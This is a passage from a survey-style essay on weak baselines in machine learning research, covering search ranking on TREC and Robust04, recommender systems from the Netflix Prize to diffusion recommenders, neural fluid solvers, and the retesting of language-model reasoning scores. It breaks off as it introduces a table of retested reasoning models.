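*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) reviewed every paper from 1998 to 2008 at SIGIR, the main conference on search, and from 2004 to 2008 at CIKM, a related conference. It found 108 papers with scores on TREC's ad hoc collections. For each paper, it plotted the scores of the baseline and the new method against the best and median official TREC entries for the same collection.

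The scores showed no upward trend. Many papers claimed significant improvements, but only three contained an ad hoc result that beat the best automatic TREC entry on the same collection. Even in 2008, many new results were below the median of a decade earlier. Terrier, a search system that anyone could download, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, and only four results published since its release in 2005 scored higher.

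The best TREC entry is a harsh standard because the top score out of many is inflated by luck (the winner's curse). Armstrong and colleagues reply that the TREC teams worked without hindsight, whereas later authors had years to study the collection. The comparison with the median entry also avoids this problem. On a different TREC task, finding the key pages of websites on a subject, published scores rose over the years, so the survey's method could detect progress.

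Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues made a more serious correction in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016). TREC queries come in short and long versions, and the best official entries often used the long one, which gives a system more information. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only short-query results, published papers beat the TREC record more than once, and on some collections most of them did. They conclude that weak baselines were common but that the evidence for a complete standstill is weaker than later authors assumed.

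### How significant gains fail to accumulate

Suppose ten groups each add a different idea to a basic system that scores 0.20, and each idea raises the score to 0.22. Each idea helps on most queries, so the difference is statistically significant, and each group truthfully reports a 10% gain. Because every group started from 0.20, the best score after ten papers is 0.22, whereas a system with all ten ideas would score 0.40 if the gains added up. If a TREC team had already reached 0.25 before the first paper, none of the ten improved systems is better than the one that already existed.

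Combining the ten ideas helps only if they correct different faults. Suppose a query has 100 relevant documents and the basic system finds 50. Adding synonyms to the query finds 10 more. Adding words from the top-ranked documents also finds 10 more, but the synonyms had already found 8 of them. Together the two ideas add 12 documents instead of 20. A strong system that already finds those 12 gains nothing from either idea.

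*Improvements That Don't Add Up*, a longer conference paper by Armstrong and colleagues on the same survey, tested this by switching common techniques on and off in a single search system. The gains added up on average but not always. They added up less well when Kharazmi and colleagues tested newer techniques, which rearrange a list of results so that it covers several meanings of an ambiguous query. They applied nine variants to 71 past TREC entries. One variant, which took the possible meanings from a public web directory, significantly improved 5 of the 19 weak entries but none of the 10 strong ones, and made 6 of the strong ones significantly worse. Another, which used TREC's own list of meanings, improved 18 of the weak entries but only 3 of the strong ones.

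The strong entries still had room to improve, since an ideal reordering of the same documents would have scored 24% higher on average than the techniques achieved. A technique's results against a weak baseline were therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a good system, and a technique that improved a weak baseline could even make a good system worse.

### Neural rankers against a method from 2004

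By 2018 many groups were using neural networks to rank documents. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin (2018) took up Sculley and colleagues' complaint about a culture of wins and asked whether these networks were better than older methods when researchers lacked the click records that search companies hold. He chose two recent papers, which he left unnamed, and reran an old method on one of their test collections, Robust04, a 2004 TREC collection of news articles with 249 judged queries.

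The old method combines BM25 and RM3. BM25, from 1994, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the document's length. RM3, from 2004, treats the top documents from a first search as relevant, adds some of their words to the query and searches again. Lin tuned the combination in two ways, and the table shows the better result for each paper.

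| Average precision on Robust04 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method in the paper | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| Best neural model in the paper | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 | 0.2973 | 0.2991 |

In the first paper, the neural model's advantage vanished. In the second, the old method easily beat the new one, although that paper's main experiments were on another collection. Lin stresses that two examples show only that such papers exist. He also had some stake in the outcome, since he helped develop Anserini, the free toolkit he used, and recommends it to the field in the essay.

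In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how common the problem was. They examined 130 papers with results on Robust04, all but a few of which came from a search of eleven journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018. They could extract usable scores from 109 papers, of which 18 proposed neural methods.

| | All 109 papers | 18 neural papers |
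|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 TREC entry | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below that median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |
| Best result above the top 2004 TREC entry | 6 (6%) | 0 |

With tuning, BM25 and RM3 scored 0.3033, beating the best result in 86 of the 109 papers and in all but two of the neural ones. The highest score in the survey, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper that combined several non-neural systems. Some of the 109 papers had other aims, such as speed, so a low score isn't always a failure. But a paper about speed doesn't particularly need a weak baseline, and a third of all the papers had a baseline below the 2004 median.

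Yang and colleagues then used each of five neural models to re-rank the documents that the strong baseline, BM25 with RM3, had found. Four produced scores between 0.2995 and 0.3051, not significantly different from the baseline's 0.3033. The fifth, DRMM, raised the score to 0.3152, a significant gain of about 0.012. That is roughly half the gain of 0.024 that DRMM's inventors had reported over a weaker baseline, from 0.255 to 0.279. The comparison is approximate because Yang and colleagues used another group's implementation of each model. A later study with different implementations and more models again found that most neural methods of that generation could not beat a good keyword search on this collection.

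### BERT and the recantation

In October 2018, two months before Lin's essay appeared, Google released BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text and needed only modest further training for a new task. It was first used for ranking on MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing questions with a public leaderboard. The score depends on how high a system ranks the first relevant passage. BM25 scored 0.165, the best system on 2 January 2019 scored 0.281, and a BERT-based ranker scored 0.359 on 7 January.

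BERT also succeeded on Robust04, where other neural models had struggled. Yang, Zhang and Lin were already applying it to the task in March 2019, in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, which cited Lin's own scepticism. Birch, a later system from Lin's group, scored individual sentences with BERT and added the best sentence scores to the keyword score. This raised average precision from 0.2903, with BM25 and RM3, to 0.3697. The gain was more than six times DRMM's over a similar baseline, and it took the score just past the 2009 record. The group had trained BERT on tweets and MS MARCO passages, and used the Robust04 judgements only to set the weight of each score.

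In December 2019, Lin published a short essay, *The neural hype, justified!*, in which he wrote that he had come to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs". He accepted that BERT and related models had brought large and real improvements, and he thanked Google for releasing the code and the trained models. Keyaki (2022) summarises the essay in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク* ("Neural Networks in the Information Retrieval Community").

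By then Lin had a stake in the new method too, as a co-inventor of Birch, but other teams also produced evidence for BERT. Lin and colleagues report that at least two other teams confirmed the MS MARCO result within weeks. At TREC 2019, where outside assessors judged the results, BERT-based systems from different teams did substantially better than earlier neural ones.

In his recantation, Lin withdrew his doubt that neural networks could improve this kind of search without private data. But he and his co-authors still report in their survey that most neural rankers before BERT had failed to beat a well-tuned keyword search on Robust04.

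Weak baselines had therefore hidden how little most of the earlier models added and how unusual BERT's gain was. Someone who replaced the second paper's BM25 baseline (0.238) with Lin's tuned version of a 2004 method (0.2991) could have reported a gain of 26%. Birch's gain over its own baseline was 27%. The two percentages look the same in an abstract, although the first comes from tuning an old technique and the second from the largest advance in years. Readers could recognise BERT's gain because the researchers who used BERT compared it with the top of a leaderboard and with good keyword search.

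The episode also shows that a general approach may be sound even when a weak baseline leaves a paper's case unproven. Lin allowed for this in 2018, when he said he would have no complaint about neural papers that admitted falling short of the best scores and claimed to offer insight instead.

### Why authors passed over the strong results

Researchers neglected strong baselines partly because they were difficult to set up. Lin searched a grid of 27,500 combinations of settings to tune RM3 alone. Published descriptions of BM25 also leave out so many details that four systems claiming to implement it gave clearly different results. But the untuned version of RM3 in Anserini beat the best result in 60 per cent of the papers on Robust04. Although Anserini is recent, Terrier had been available since 2005, and citing a TREC score took no computation.

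Authors were partly responsible for the remaining difficulty. The 108 papers in the first survey used 83 test collections, which their authors had made by splitting or combining 11 original ones. Scores from different collections are not comparable, so an author who used a custom subset had no published score to cite. Some had good reasons to use a subset, but doing so also spared them an unwelcome comparison.

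A plausible explanation for the years before 2009 is that researchers did not know their improvements weren't adding up. TREC recorded the best score for each collection, but nobody kept a running record of later results. Kharazmi and his co-authors contrast this with speech recognition, where researchers charted the best accuracy year by year, and with music retrieval, where similar charts showed a plateau and prompted researchers to move on to other problems. Armstrong and his co-authors were troubled that almost nobody had remarked on the lack of progress in search.

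After 2009 this defence is weaker. By October 2018, other papers had cited *Improvements That Don't Add Up* more than 130 times, and organisers had held workshops on the issues it raised. Yet Kharazmi and his co-authors checked seven papers from 2010 to 2012 on making search results cover several meanings of a query, and found that none used a strong baseline. Individual authors may still not have known about stronger baselines. Lin remarks that many new students found it hard to believe that anything had existed before neural networks. But if researchers in the field had cared about strong baselines, they would have taught their students where to find them by then.

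Reviewers could have supplied the missing knowledge, but evidently they often did not. Every conference paper in the first survey had passed review at SIGIR or CIKM, and Armstrong and his co-authors complain that reviewers seemed ready to accept demonstrably weak results. Lin contrasts this with research on language processing, where authors usually copy the results table from the previous best paper and add a row. He thinks the hand-picked comparisons common in search would probably not pass review there. If he is right, reviewers' expectations matter, because the two fields use similar methods and computers. Copying the table stops an author from ignoring the best known score, but the copied score may come from a method that nobody had tuned properly, as the language-model experiments of 2017 showed.

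Indifferent reviewers let weak baselines through, and Lin attributes authors' choice of them to self-interest. As in the author's-choice model, tuning the baseline only hurts the author's chances of publication. Lin calls this a collective action problem, because an author who insists on strong baselines falls behind competitors who don't. He also suspects confirmation bias, and says he is not accusing anyone of misconduct.

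The failure of a free tool gives this account some support. Alongside their survey, Armstrong and his co-authors built EvaluatIR, an online database where researchers could upload results and compare them with everyone else's. If ignorance and inconvenience had been the only obstacles, the tool should have been popular, but it never caught on, and several later efforts also failed. One reason, which its makers had foreseen, was that few new methods could compete with established systems, so a paper that used the database honestly risked immediate rejection. But uploading results is also extra work that earns no credit, and many academic databases fail for that reason alone.

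One detail in Lin's essay counts against explaining weak baselines purely by self-interest. The first paper tuned one of its keyword baselines about as well as Lin could. Its comparison was weak because it built RM3 on that method, when BM25 would have been a slightly better foundation. Researchers who wanted a weak baseline would hardly have tuned it so carefully. The second paper fits the self-interest explanation better. It called its BM25 baseline "very strong", although that baseline scored well below Lin's, and it left out RM3.

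Novelty bias may also have played a part. Lin calculated that RM3 would score 0.4402 with the best settings for each query, compared with 0.3020 with the best single setting for all queries. No real system can choose perfectly, so 0.4402 is an upper limit, but it suggests that known methods had a lot of unused potential. Lin proposed a research programme to pursue this potential, predicted that people would find the idea boring, and suggested, half in jest, renaming it the "self-driving search engine".

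He seriously proposed that conference organisers forbid weak baselines, as they already forbid plagiarism and double submission. They could tell authors that a plain keyword method does not count as a competitive baseline and ask reviewers to assess the comparison. Because the rule would apply to everyone, no author would lose out by following it. It would also test the incentive explanation, because it would change the rewards but not the difficulty of using a strong baseline.

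## Film recommendations: the same method under two reward systems

Research on film recommendation offers a rough version of the test that Lin's ban on weak baselines would provide, because people worked on the same method under two reward systems. From 2006 to 2009, entrants in a prize contest, where only scores counted, kept improving the score of a method called matrix factorisation. From 2013, researchers used it in academic papers as a baseline for new methods of their own, and the scores they published for it were far worse than it could achieve.

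### Predicting a star rating

Researchers often study recommender systems by hiding some of the star ratings that users gave to films and having a program predict them from the rest. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most of its cells are empty because users typically rate only a small fraction of the films.

Matrix factorisation fills the empty cells by giving every user and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the user's numbers by the film's matching numbers and adds the results. If a user has the numbers 1.0 and −0.5 and a film has 0.8 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The program then predicts a rating 0.6 stars higher than it would from the user's and film's averages alone. It usually learns the numbers from the known ratings by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step until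 the predictions fit, or by a Bayesian method, which draws many plausible sets of numbers and averages their predictions.

The usual score is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared prediction error. Lower is better. Errors of 0, 1 and 2 stars give an RMSE of √(5/3), or about 1.29. Improvements tend to be hundredths of a star.

### Five years of MovieLens papers

MovieLens 10M contains ten million ratings from a film site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Authors normally train models on a random 90% of the ratings and test them on the other 10%. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) collected published results for eleven new methods, most of them from leading conferences. They also reran the old methods that the papers introducing the new methods had used as baselines.

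| Method on MovieLens 10M | Who ran it | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, gradient descent ("RSVD") | Authors of a rival method | 0.8256 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian | Authors of a rival method | 0.8197 |
| Matrix factorisation, gradient descent ("Biased MF") | Authors of a rival method | 0.8030 |
| LLORMA, a new method of 2013 | Its inventors | 0.7815 |
| MRMA, the best new method (2017) | Its inventors | 0.7634 |
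| Matrix factorisation, gradient descent | Rendle and colleagues | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian | Rendle and colleagues | 0.7633 |
| The same, with dates and viewing records | Rendle and colleagues | 0.7485 |

Careful set-up improved the Bayesian version by 0.0564, enough to match the best new method. The new methods had improved by 0.0181 from LLORMA to MRMA, less than a third as much. Extensions from the Netflix contest did better still by using the date of each rating and which films a user had rated, regardless of the score. The best combination beat MRMA by 0.0149.

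That last comparison is slightly uneven because, under the contest's rules, the extended models could see which films each user had rated in the test data, though not the ratings themselves. Rendle and his co-authors report that scores were slightly worse without this information from the test data, but that knowing which films a user had rated was still very useful. The tie between MRMA and the plain Bayesian version does not depend on this information.

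The published table already showed signs of a problem. "RSVD" and "Biased MF" are two names for essentially the same method, yet their reported scores differ by 0.0226, more than the whole improvement from LLORMA to MRMA. Bayesian training had worked best for matrix factorisation on the Netflix data, but on MovieLens it appeared to be one of the worst methods.

### Why the usual checks missed the error

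Many of the MovieLens papers met the usual standards for careful experiments. They reported statistical significance, used public data and a simple test procedure, and searched for good hyperparameters. Rendle and colleagues explain why none of this exposed the weak baselines.

A significance test compares the difference between two methods with the variation from one run to the next. One paper gave a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for its Bayesian baseline. Rendle and his co-authors later found an improvement about 140 times as large. The low standard deviation meant that the baseline scored nearly the same from run to run with the paper's settings, but it didn't rule out better settings.

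Shared code has the same limitation, because anyone who reruns a badly configured baseline gets the same bad score. There was plenty of public code for matrix factorisation and plenty of descriptions of what had worked in the contest.

A hyperparameter search can fail because it covers the wrong range of values or because it omits choices that the author never thought to vary, such as whether to shuffle the training data or how to set the model's initial parameter values. Someone experienced with a method may find these choices too obvious to write down, leaving newcomers with no way of knowing about them.

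For gradient descent, Rendle and his co-authors tried only eight combinations of settings, pairing two learning rates with four strengths of a penalty that discourages extreme numbers. They could keep the search this small because they took the ranges from settings that had worked on the Netflix data. With 64 numbers per user and film, the method reached 0.7756, far better than the 0.8030 and 0.8256 in earlier papers. Because so few combinations were needed, a lack of computing power probably doesn't explain the weaker earlier results, but a lack of experience might. Yehuda Koren had invented some of the extensions and belonged to the team that won the contest, and Steffen Rendle had written the software for the rerun. They knew the old methods unusually well and had some stake in the methods' reputation.

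### A contest that paid only for accuracy

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to beat the RMSE of its own recommender, 0.9514, by 10%. It released about 100 million ratings and kept others secret for testing. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on half of the secret ratings, the quiz set, and Netflix used the other half to choose the winner.

Entrants soon recognised matrix factorisation as promising and kept working on it. In 2007 one entrant reported a quiz score of 0.9094 for the plain method, without dates or viewing records. By 2008 another group had lowered this to 0.8985, an improvement of 0.0109. For comparison, the leading team, which combined many models, improved its score by 0.0096 between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. These scores are not comparable with those on MovieLens, because Netflix tested predictions of each user's most recent ratings,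 which are harder to predict.

Some of the improvement came from a different training algorithm rather than better settings. The group that reached 0.8985 used this algorithm to train the same model and published the method under a new name. Rendle and his co-authors count it as plain matrix factorisation because the model is the same, but its inventors could also present it as new.

The contest rewarded a low error however a team achieved it. Improving an old method gave an entrant a better entry, or a better component for one, since the top teams combined many models. For researchers writing MovieLens papers, a good result from an old method was hard to publish because reviewers value novelty. Rendle and his co-authors think this difference is why the contest produced reliable scores for simple methods and MovieLens did not. In the author's-choice model, a contestant is rewarded for the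 higher of *N* and *B*, while an author is rewarded for the gap *N* − *B*, so time spent on the old method helps the contestant and hurts the author.

### What else differed between the two

The two cases make a rough natural experiment because the task, the method and the measure of error were nearly the same, but the reward was different. However, nobody assigned researchers to a reward, and other things differed too.

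Prize money attracted far more people than an academic benchmark does, and they concentrated on one data set for three years. More effort should improve every method, old or new, so it could explain the contest's good baselines without any role for novelty. Researchers using MovieLens did put enough work into their own methods to reach 0.7634, which suggests that they divided their effort unevenly. But Rendle and his co-authors point out that the new methods might also improve with more careful tuning. If they would improve as much as the old ones, a general lack of effort or skill would explain the weak baselines better than unequal treatment would.

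The secret test ratings stopped entrants from tuning their models on the answers. Researchers using MovieLens had no such safeguard, but tuning on the test data would have made their baselines look better. The leaderboard is a more serious confounder. The organiser scored everyone in the same way, so a contestant could see that a score for plain matrix factorisation was poor. MovieLens 10M had no similarly trusted score, so others were less likely to notice a weak baseline.

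The order of events partly offsets these differences. The MovieLens papers appeared after the contest, when its lessons were public, so a good baseline should have been easier to produce than it was for the first contestants. Between 2013 and 2017, anyone who only wanted the MovieLens record could have taken it with methods developed for the Netflix data, but apparently nobody did. Researchers may not have known the record was so easy to beat, or they may have known they could not publish the result.

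So competing for the best score doesn't have to weaken baselines. In the contest it improved them, because winning with a known method counted as much as winning with a new one. On MovieLens, authors also needed a new method, so known methods were useful to them mainly as something to beat. A cleaner test would be a contest with the same prize money, data and secret test set, but with prizes only for new methods. If the incentive explanation is right, entrants would then neglect the old ones.

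The Netflix Prize led to new ideas, although a common objection to contests is that chasing a leaderboard can limit innovation (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio et al., 2019, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*). Koren's team reached 0.8998 with plain matrix factorisation and 0.8762 after adding dates and viewing records. The contestants had measured this gain against a well-tuned baseline, and it held up years later on MovieLens, where the same additions improved the Bayesian version from 0.7633 to 0.7523.

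### Neural recommenders against simple methods

Recommender research has largely moved from predicting ratings to top-n recommendation, in which a program chooses a short list of items for each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked whether neural networks had improved these lists. They searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 relevant papers. Only seven (39%) came with usable code and at least one available data set.

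For each of the seven neural networks, they kept the original data, test procedure and reported settings, and added simple baselines, each tuned with up to 35 trials. Some baselines were nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend items similar to those a user already likes, or items that similar users like. Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but it did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear method from 2011.

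The best known of the seven was NeuMF, a 2017 network that its inventors presented as a generalisation of matrix factorisation. The table shows how often a method's top ten suggestions included an item the researchers had hidden, so higher is better.

| Method | Pinterest | MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items, same for everyone | 0.274 | 0.453 |
| Nearest neighbours, item-based | 0.874 | 0.660 |
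| NeuMF | 0.872 | 0.712 |
| SLIM | not tested | 0.716 |

NeuMF clearly beat nearest neighbours on the film data. Its differences from the best older method are tiny on both data sets, so "no better" is a more accurate description than "worse". NeuMF's inventors had tuned only the number of neighbours in their nearest-neighbour baseline.

Later authors adopted NeuMF as a state-of-the-art baseline. A new network could beat it and still be no better than a method from 2011. An author who compares a new network only with recent networks may therefore have a weak baseline even after tuning every model properly.

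In their longer study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues covered 26 papers and could rerun 12 of them. Simple methods beat eight of the 12 networks. Once the baselines included SLIM and matrix factorisation, only Mult-VAE was clearly better than the older methods, and only on one data set. The winner's curse biases these counts somewhat towards the older methods, because each network had to beat the best of several rivals. But authors who share working code may be more careful than those who don't, so the other 14 papers may have been worse.

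Lack of computing power is again a poor explanation. On MovieLens 1M, NeuMF took four hours to train on a machine with a graphics processor, while SLIM took four minutes without using the graphics processor. It is more plausible that researchers left out some of the other baselines because they didn't know about them, since two simple methods based on random walks between users and items did well but had few citations. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suspect confirmation bias and also blame academic incentives, but they did not measure either.

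Some errors directly inflated the new methods' results. In several cases, the code showed that authors had used the test data to decide when to stop training. SpectralCF, a 2018 method, appeared to beat the best simple baseline by 50% on MovieLens, but only on the training and test split its authors had supplied. When Ferrari Dacrema and his co-authors split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, even a list of the most popular items did about as well as SpectralCF or better.

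### Re-examinations in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found similar problems in newer kinds of recommender. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) looked at networks that try to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as a gift or background music. They could run the code for five of 13 papers (38%), almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five networks did worse than at least one traditional method. Two of them were beaten on every data set by every traditional method the researchers could run except recommending popular items, so picking the best of several baselines cannot explain those two results.

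The five papers also show how a weak baseline can look fair. Each used a fixed length for the lists of numbers that represent users and items in at least some of its models, and one set it to 64 for all models "for a fair comparison". But the best length differs between methods, so using the same length for all of them can handicap a baseline that needs a longer list, much as leaving it untuned would. Most of the baseline scores in one 2024 paper were also identical to those in a 2023 paper, so any weakness in the older baselines carried over.

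*Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested four recommenders published in 2023 and 2024 that use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and are best known for generating images. For each recommender, at least one existing baseline did as well or better. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) extended the study to nine recommenders in a paper with the same title. They could fully reproduce only 25% of the reported results, and well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat the scores in the original papers.

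Ferrari Dacrema is an author of all these re-examinations from 2019 onwards, and Jannach of nearly all. A group known for finding weak baselines has a stake in finding more. But Benigni and colleagues cite similar findings by other groups, which show that matrix factorisation methods from 2008 and 2009 can still compete with recent models when tuned. Shehzad and colleagues point to contrary evidence from a study of networks that treat users and items as a graph, in which some complex models beat carefully tuned traditional ones. They also stress that five papers cannot support conclusions about the whole field.

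### How the criticised authors responded

For the longer 2019 study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues wrote to every team whose paper lacked usable code. They received no reply about 10 of the 14 papers that they could not reproduce. Some teams did send unpublished code, which allowed the study to include two more networks. The NeuRec team helped investigate why that network's published results would not reproduce, but the cause remained unclear. The SpectralCF team did not explain its unusual test data. In the 2025 study of intent-aware recommenders, Shehzad and colleagues asked about discrepancies or missing settings in several papers, without success.

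Authors with sound results might also ignore a request for old code, because preparing it for strangers takes time and earns little credit. Silence therefore doesn't mean the results are unsound, but it does leave one side of the argument almost unrepresented.

Other researchers who work on diffusion recommenders have taken up the criticism. *Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a common test framework for 14 such models. It says that it does not assume diffusion is better than other approaches, though it still sees strong potential in it. It attributes unfair comparisons mainly to inconsistent data, training and test procedures, which make fair testing difficult, and does not discuss incentives. A shared framework makes diffusion models comparable with one another, but finding out whether any of them is an improvement requires comparing them with well-tuned older methods.

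### Paying researchers to rerun old methods

The field has also changed the rewards a little. In 2020, RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, opened a track for papers that repeat earlier experiments. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, counted 51 papers in the track by 2025. The yearly number rose from two to 22, but much of the growth came after 2023, when the organisers began to accept data sets, software and surveys as well. In 2025, 13 of the papers did not repeat earlier work.

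Rerunning an old method can bring recognition. A 2020 paper led by Rendle found that well-tuned matrix factorisation could beat NeuMF's approach, and it had 365 citations by February 2026. Of the other 14 papers from the track's first four years, 13 had fewer than 60. Much of the paper's success may be due to the fame of the method it challenged, so it does not show that routine checks are rewarded.

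The weak baselines in the diffusion papers of 2023 and 2024 appeared after the track had opened, but this is not strong evidence against the incentive explanation. The track rewards people who check other researchers' methods, and an author proposing a new method still gains from a wide gap over the baseline. For 2026, the organisers narrowed the track again to reproductions and resources such as data sets. They also require reproductions to offer new scientific insights beyond rerunning earlier experiments, so a researcher who only confirms an old method's published score may still have little to submit.

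## How common weak baselines are: audits of fluid simulation and language-model reasoning

Critics tend to retest methods they already doubt, so a series of failed retests does not show how often baselines are weak. An audit gives a better estimate, because the auditor defines a set of papers, applies the same test for a weak baseline to each one, and counts the failures. The survey of 109 search papers on the Robust04 collection was such an audit, and the share of papers that failed depended heavily on the standard used.

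McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, audited research that uses neural networks to simulate fluids and judged the baseline weak in 79% of the papers that claimed an improvement. In 2025, audits of language-model reasoning research covered fewer papers but included new measurements, which help show how much of a claimed gain remains under a proper comparison.

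### Two rules for a fair comparison

Engineers predict the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities such as velocity change in space and time. A standard numerical solver typically divides space into a grid and computes an approximate solution. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on a solver's output can produce an answer faster, usually with a larger error. McGreivy and Hakim think such networks might have an advantage only in speed, so the case for a network depends on which solver it is timed against.

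McGreivy and Hakim listed every author they knew in the area, read the titles of everything those authors had published since 2016, and added the co-authors of each qualifying paper to the list. They also went through all the papers that cited either of two key articles. To qualify, a paper had to use machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compare its speed, or a proxy for speed such as grid resolution, with that of a standard solver. The search ended on 1 April 2023 and produced 358 candidates, of which 82 qualified. McGreivy and Hakim excluded weather and climate models. They also excluded physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn to satisfy the equation directly, because specialists already knew that these were slower than standard solvers.

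Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, four reported doing worse and two reported similar or mixed results. McGreivy and Hakim took the main claim of each of the 76, from the abstract where possible, and applied two rules:

- **Equal accuracy.** The authors must compare the network and the solver at the same accuracy or the same running time. Otherwise they may time a rough network against a very precise solver, which could also run much faster on a coarser grid. Without this rule, a solver could appear to be a hundred times faster than itself.
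- **Efficient solver.** The authors must compare the network with a solver that is efficient for the equation in question, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than a good one.

Sixty papers broke at least one rule, 14 passed and two were doubtful. The share depends on what counts as weak:

| Definition of a weak baseline | Papers | Share of the 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient solver | 25 | 33% |
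| Unequal accuracy | at least 41 | at least 54% |
| Either fault | 60 | 79% |
| Either fault, including doubtful cases | 62 | 82% |

When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper met a rule, they counted it as passing, so 79% is a cautious figure by their own standard. They also emailed every paper's authors and received 15 responses about 23 papers. Six of the responses expressed disagreement, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their ratings.

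None of the 14 papers that passed gave a speed-up of more than five times as its main result, while several of the 60 claimed 10,000 times or more. One would expect this difference if weak baselines inflate the gains.

### How a claimed speed-up shrinks

In *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Convergence Guarantees*, Hsieh and colleagues reported that their network solved Poisson's equation, which is used to compute pressure in a fluid, two to three times as fast as a state-of-the-art solver at equal accuracy. On a 256 × 256 grid, their baseline, from the software package FEniCS, took almost 20 seconds, so the network would have needed roughly 7 to 10 seconds.

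McGreivy and Hakim solved the equation on a square grid of the same size with LU decomposition, a textbook method that solves the system of equations directly instead of by repeated approximation. It took 12 milliseconds, which is about 1,700 times as fast as the original baseline. The network, which was claimed to be two or three times as fast as that baseline, took between about 550 and 830 times as long as LU decomposition.

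Hsieh and colleagues took some care in choosing their solver, trying several methods in FEniCS and keeping the fastest. It was of a type that specialists recommend for large grids, but direct methods are faster on small ones. McGreivy and Hakim say that even researchers with years of experience find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given problem.

Comparing a network with a more accurate solver can also exaggerate the network's speed advantage. In the most cited of the 76 papers, Li and colleagues introduced the Fourier Neural Operator as up to three orders of magnitude faster than traditional solvers. Their network took 0.005 seconds and their solver 2.2 seconds, but the solver was much more accurate. When McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with another solver on a grid of 7 × 7 cells, the network was only seven times as fast, and it ran on a graphics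 processor while the solver ran on a laptop.

A sevenfold speed-up may still be useful, but the network has to repay the cost of producing its training data and training it. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors report how many runs this takes:

*N* = *C* / (*t* × (1 − 1/*s*))

Here *C* is the time spent on data and training, *t* is the solver's time per run at equal accuracy and *s* is the speed-up. Suppose data and training take ten hours. If each run saves almost 2.2 seconds, the network recovers that time after about 16,400 runs. If the fair baseline takes 0.035 seconds, seven times as long as the network, each run saves 0.03 seconds and recovering the ten hours takes 1.2 million runs.

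McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparisons in ten papers with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the baseline beat the neural network. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also had some stake in the result, since they work on numerical methods and three of the reruns used a scheme that Hakim helped develop.

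### Results that authors leave out

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers were withholding negative results. They examined 232 abstracts that described experimental results, all from papers citing one well-known neural solver. Of these, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

They then compared the 76 winning papers with 60 papers on PINNs. The PINN researchers had run a standard solver to check their networks' accuracy, so they must have noticed that the solver was faster. The speed comparison appeared in the abstracts of 61 winning papers (80%) but only five PINN papers (8%). Only seven PINN papers mentioned it anywhere.

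Part of this contrast comes from how McGreivy and Hakim built the two groups. They included a paper in the winning group only if it compared speeds, but did not require this of the PINN papers. Of the seven PINN papers that did compare speeds, five put the comparison in the abstract, which is close to the rate among the winners. It is more telling that 53 of the 60 PINN papers omit an unfavourable comparison that would have been easy to make. But without knowing how many papers on fast networks also omit speed, it is hard to tell how many of these omissions are due to the bad result.

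### Reasoning models tested again

Unlike the fluid papers, which used a rival method as the baseline, research on training language models to reason often uses the same model before the new training, so researchers don't have to re-implement anything. The usual training technique is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts math problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely.

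Testing the untrained model properly is still difficult, because its score depends on the wording of the prompt, the amount of randomness in its answers, the maximum length of an answer and the program that extracts the final result from the text. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured some of these effects in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Scores on small tests like this varied widely from run to run, and moving a model to a different computer cluster could change its score by up to 8 points.

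Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models with settings suited to each, averaging ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. Several of the models started from DeepSeek's small model R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7 on AIME'24. The table compares the retested and published scores of three of these models. It also includes a separate retest from *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

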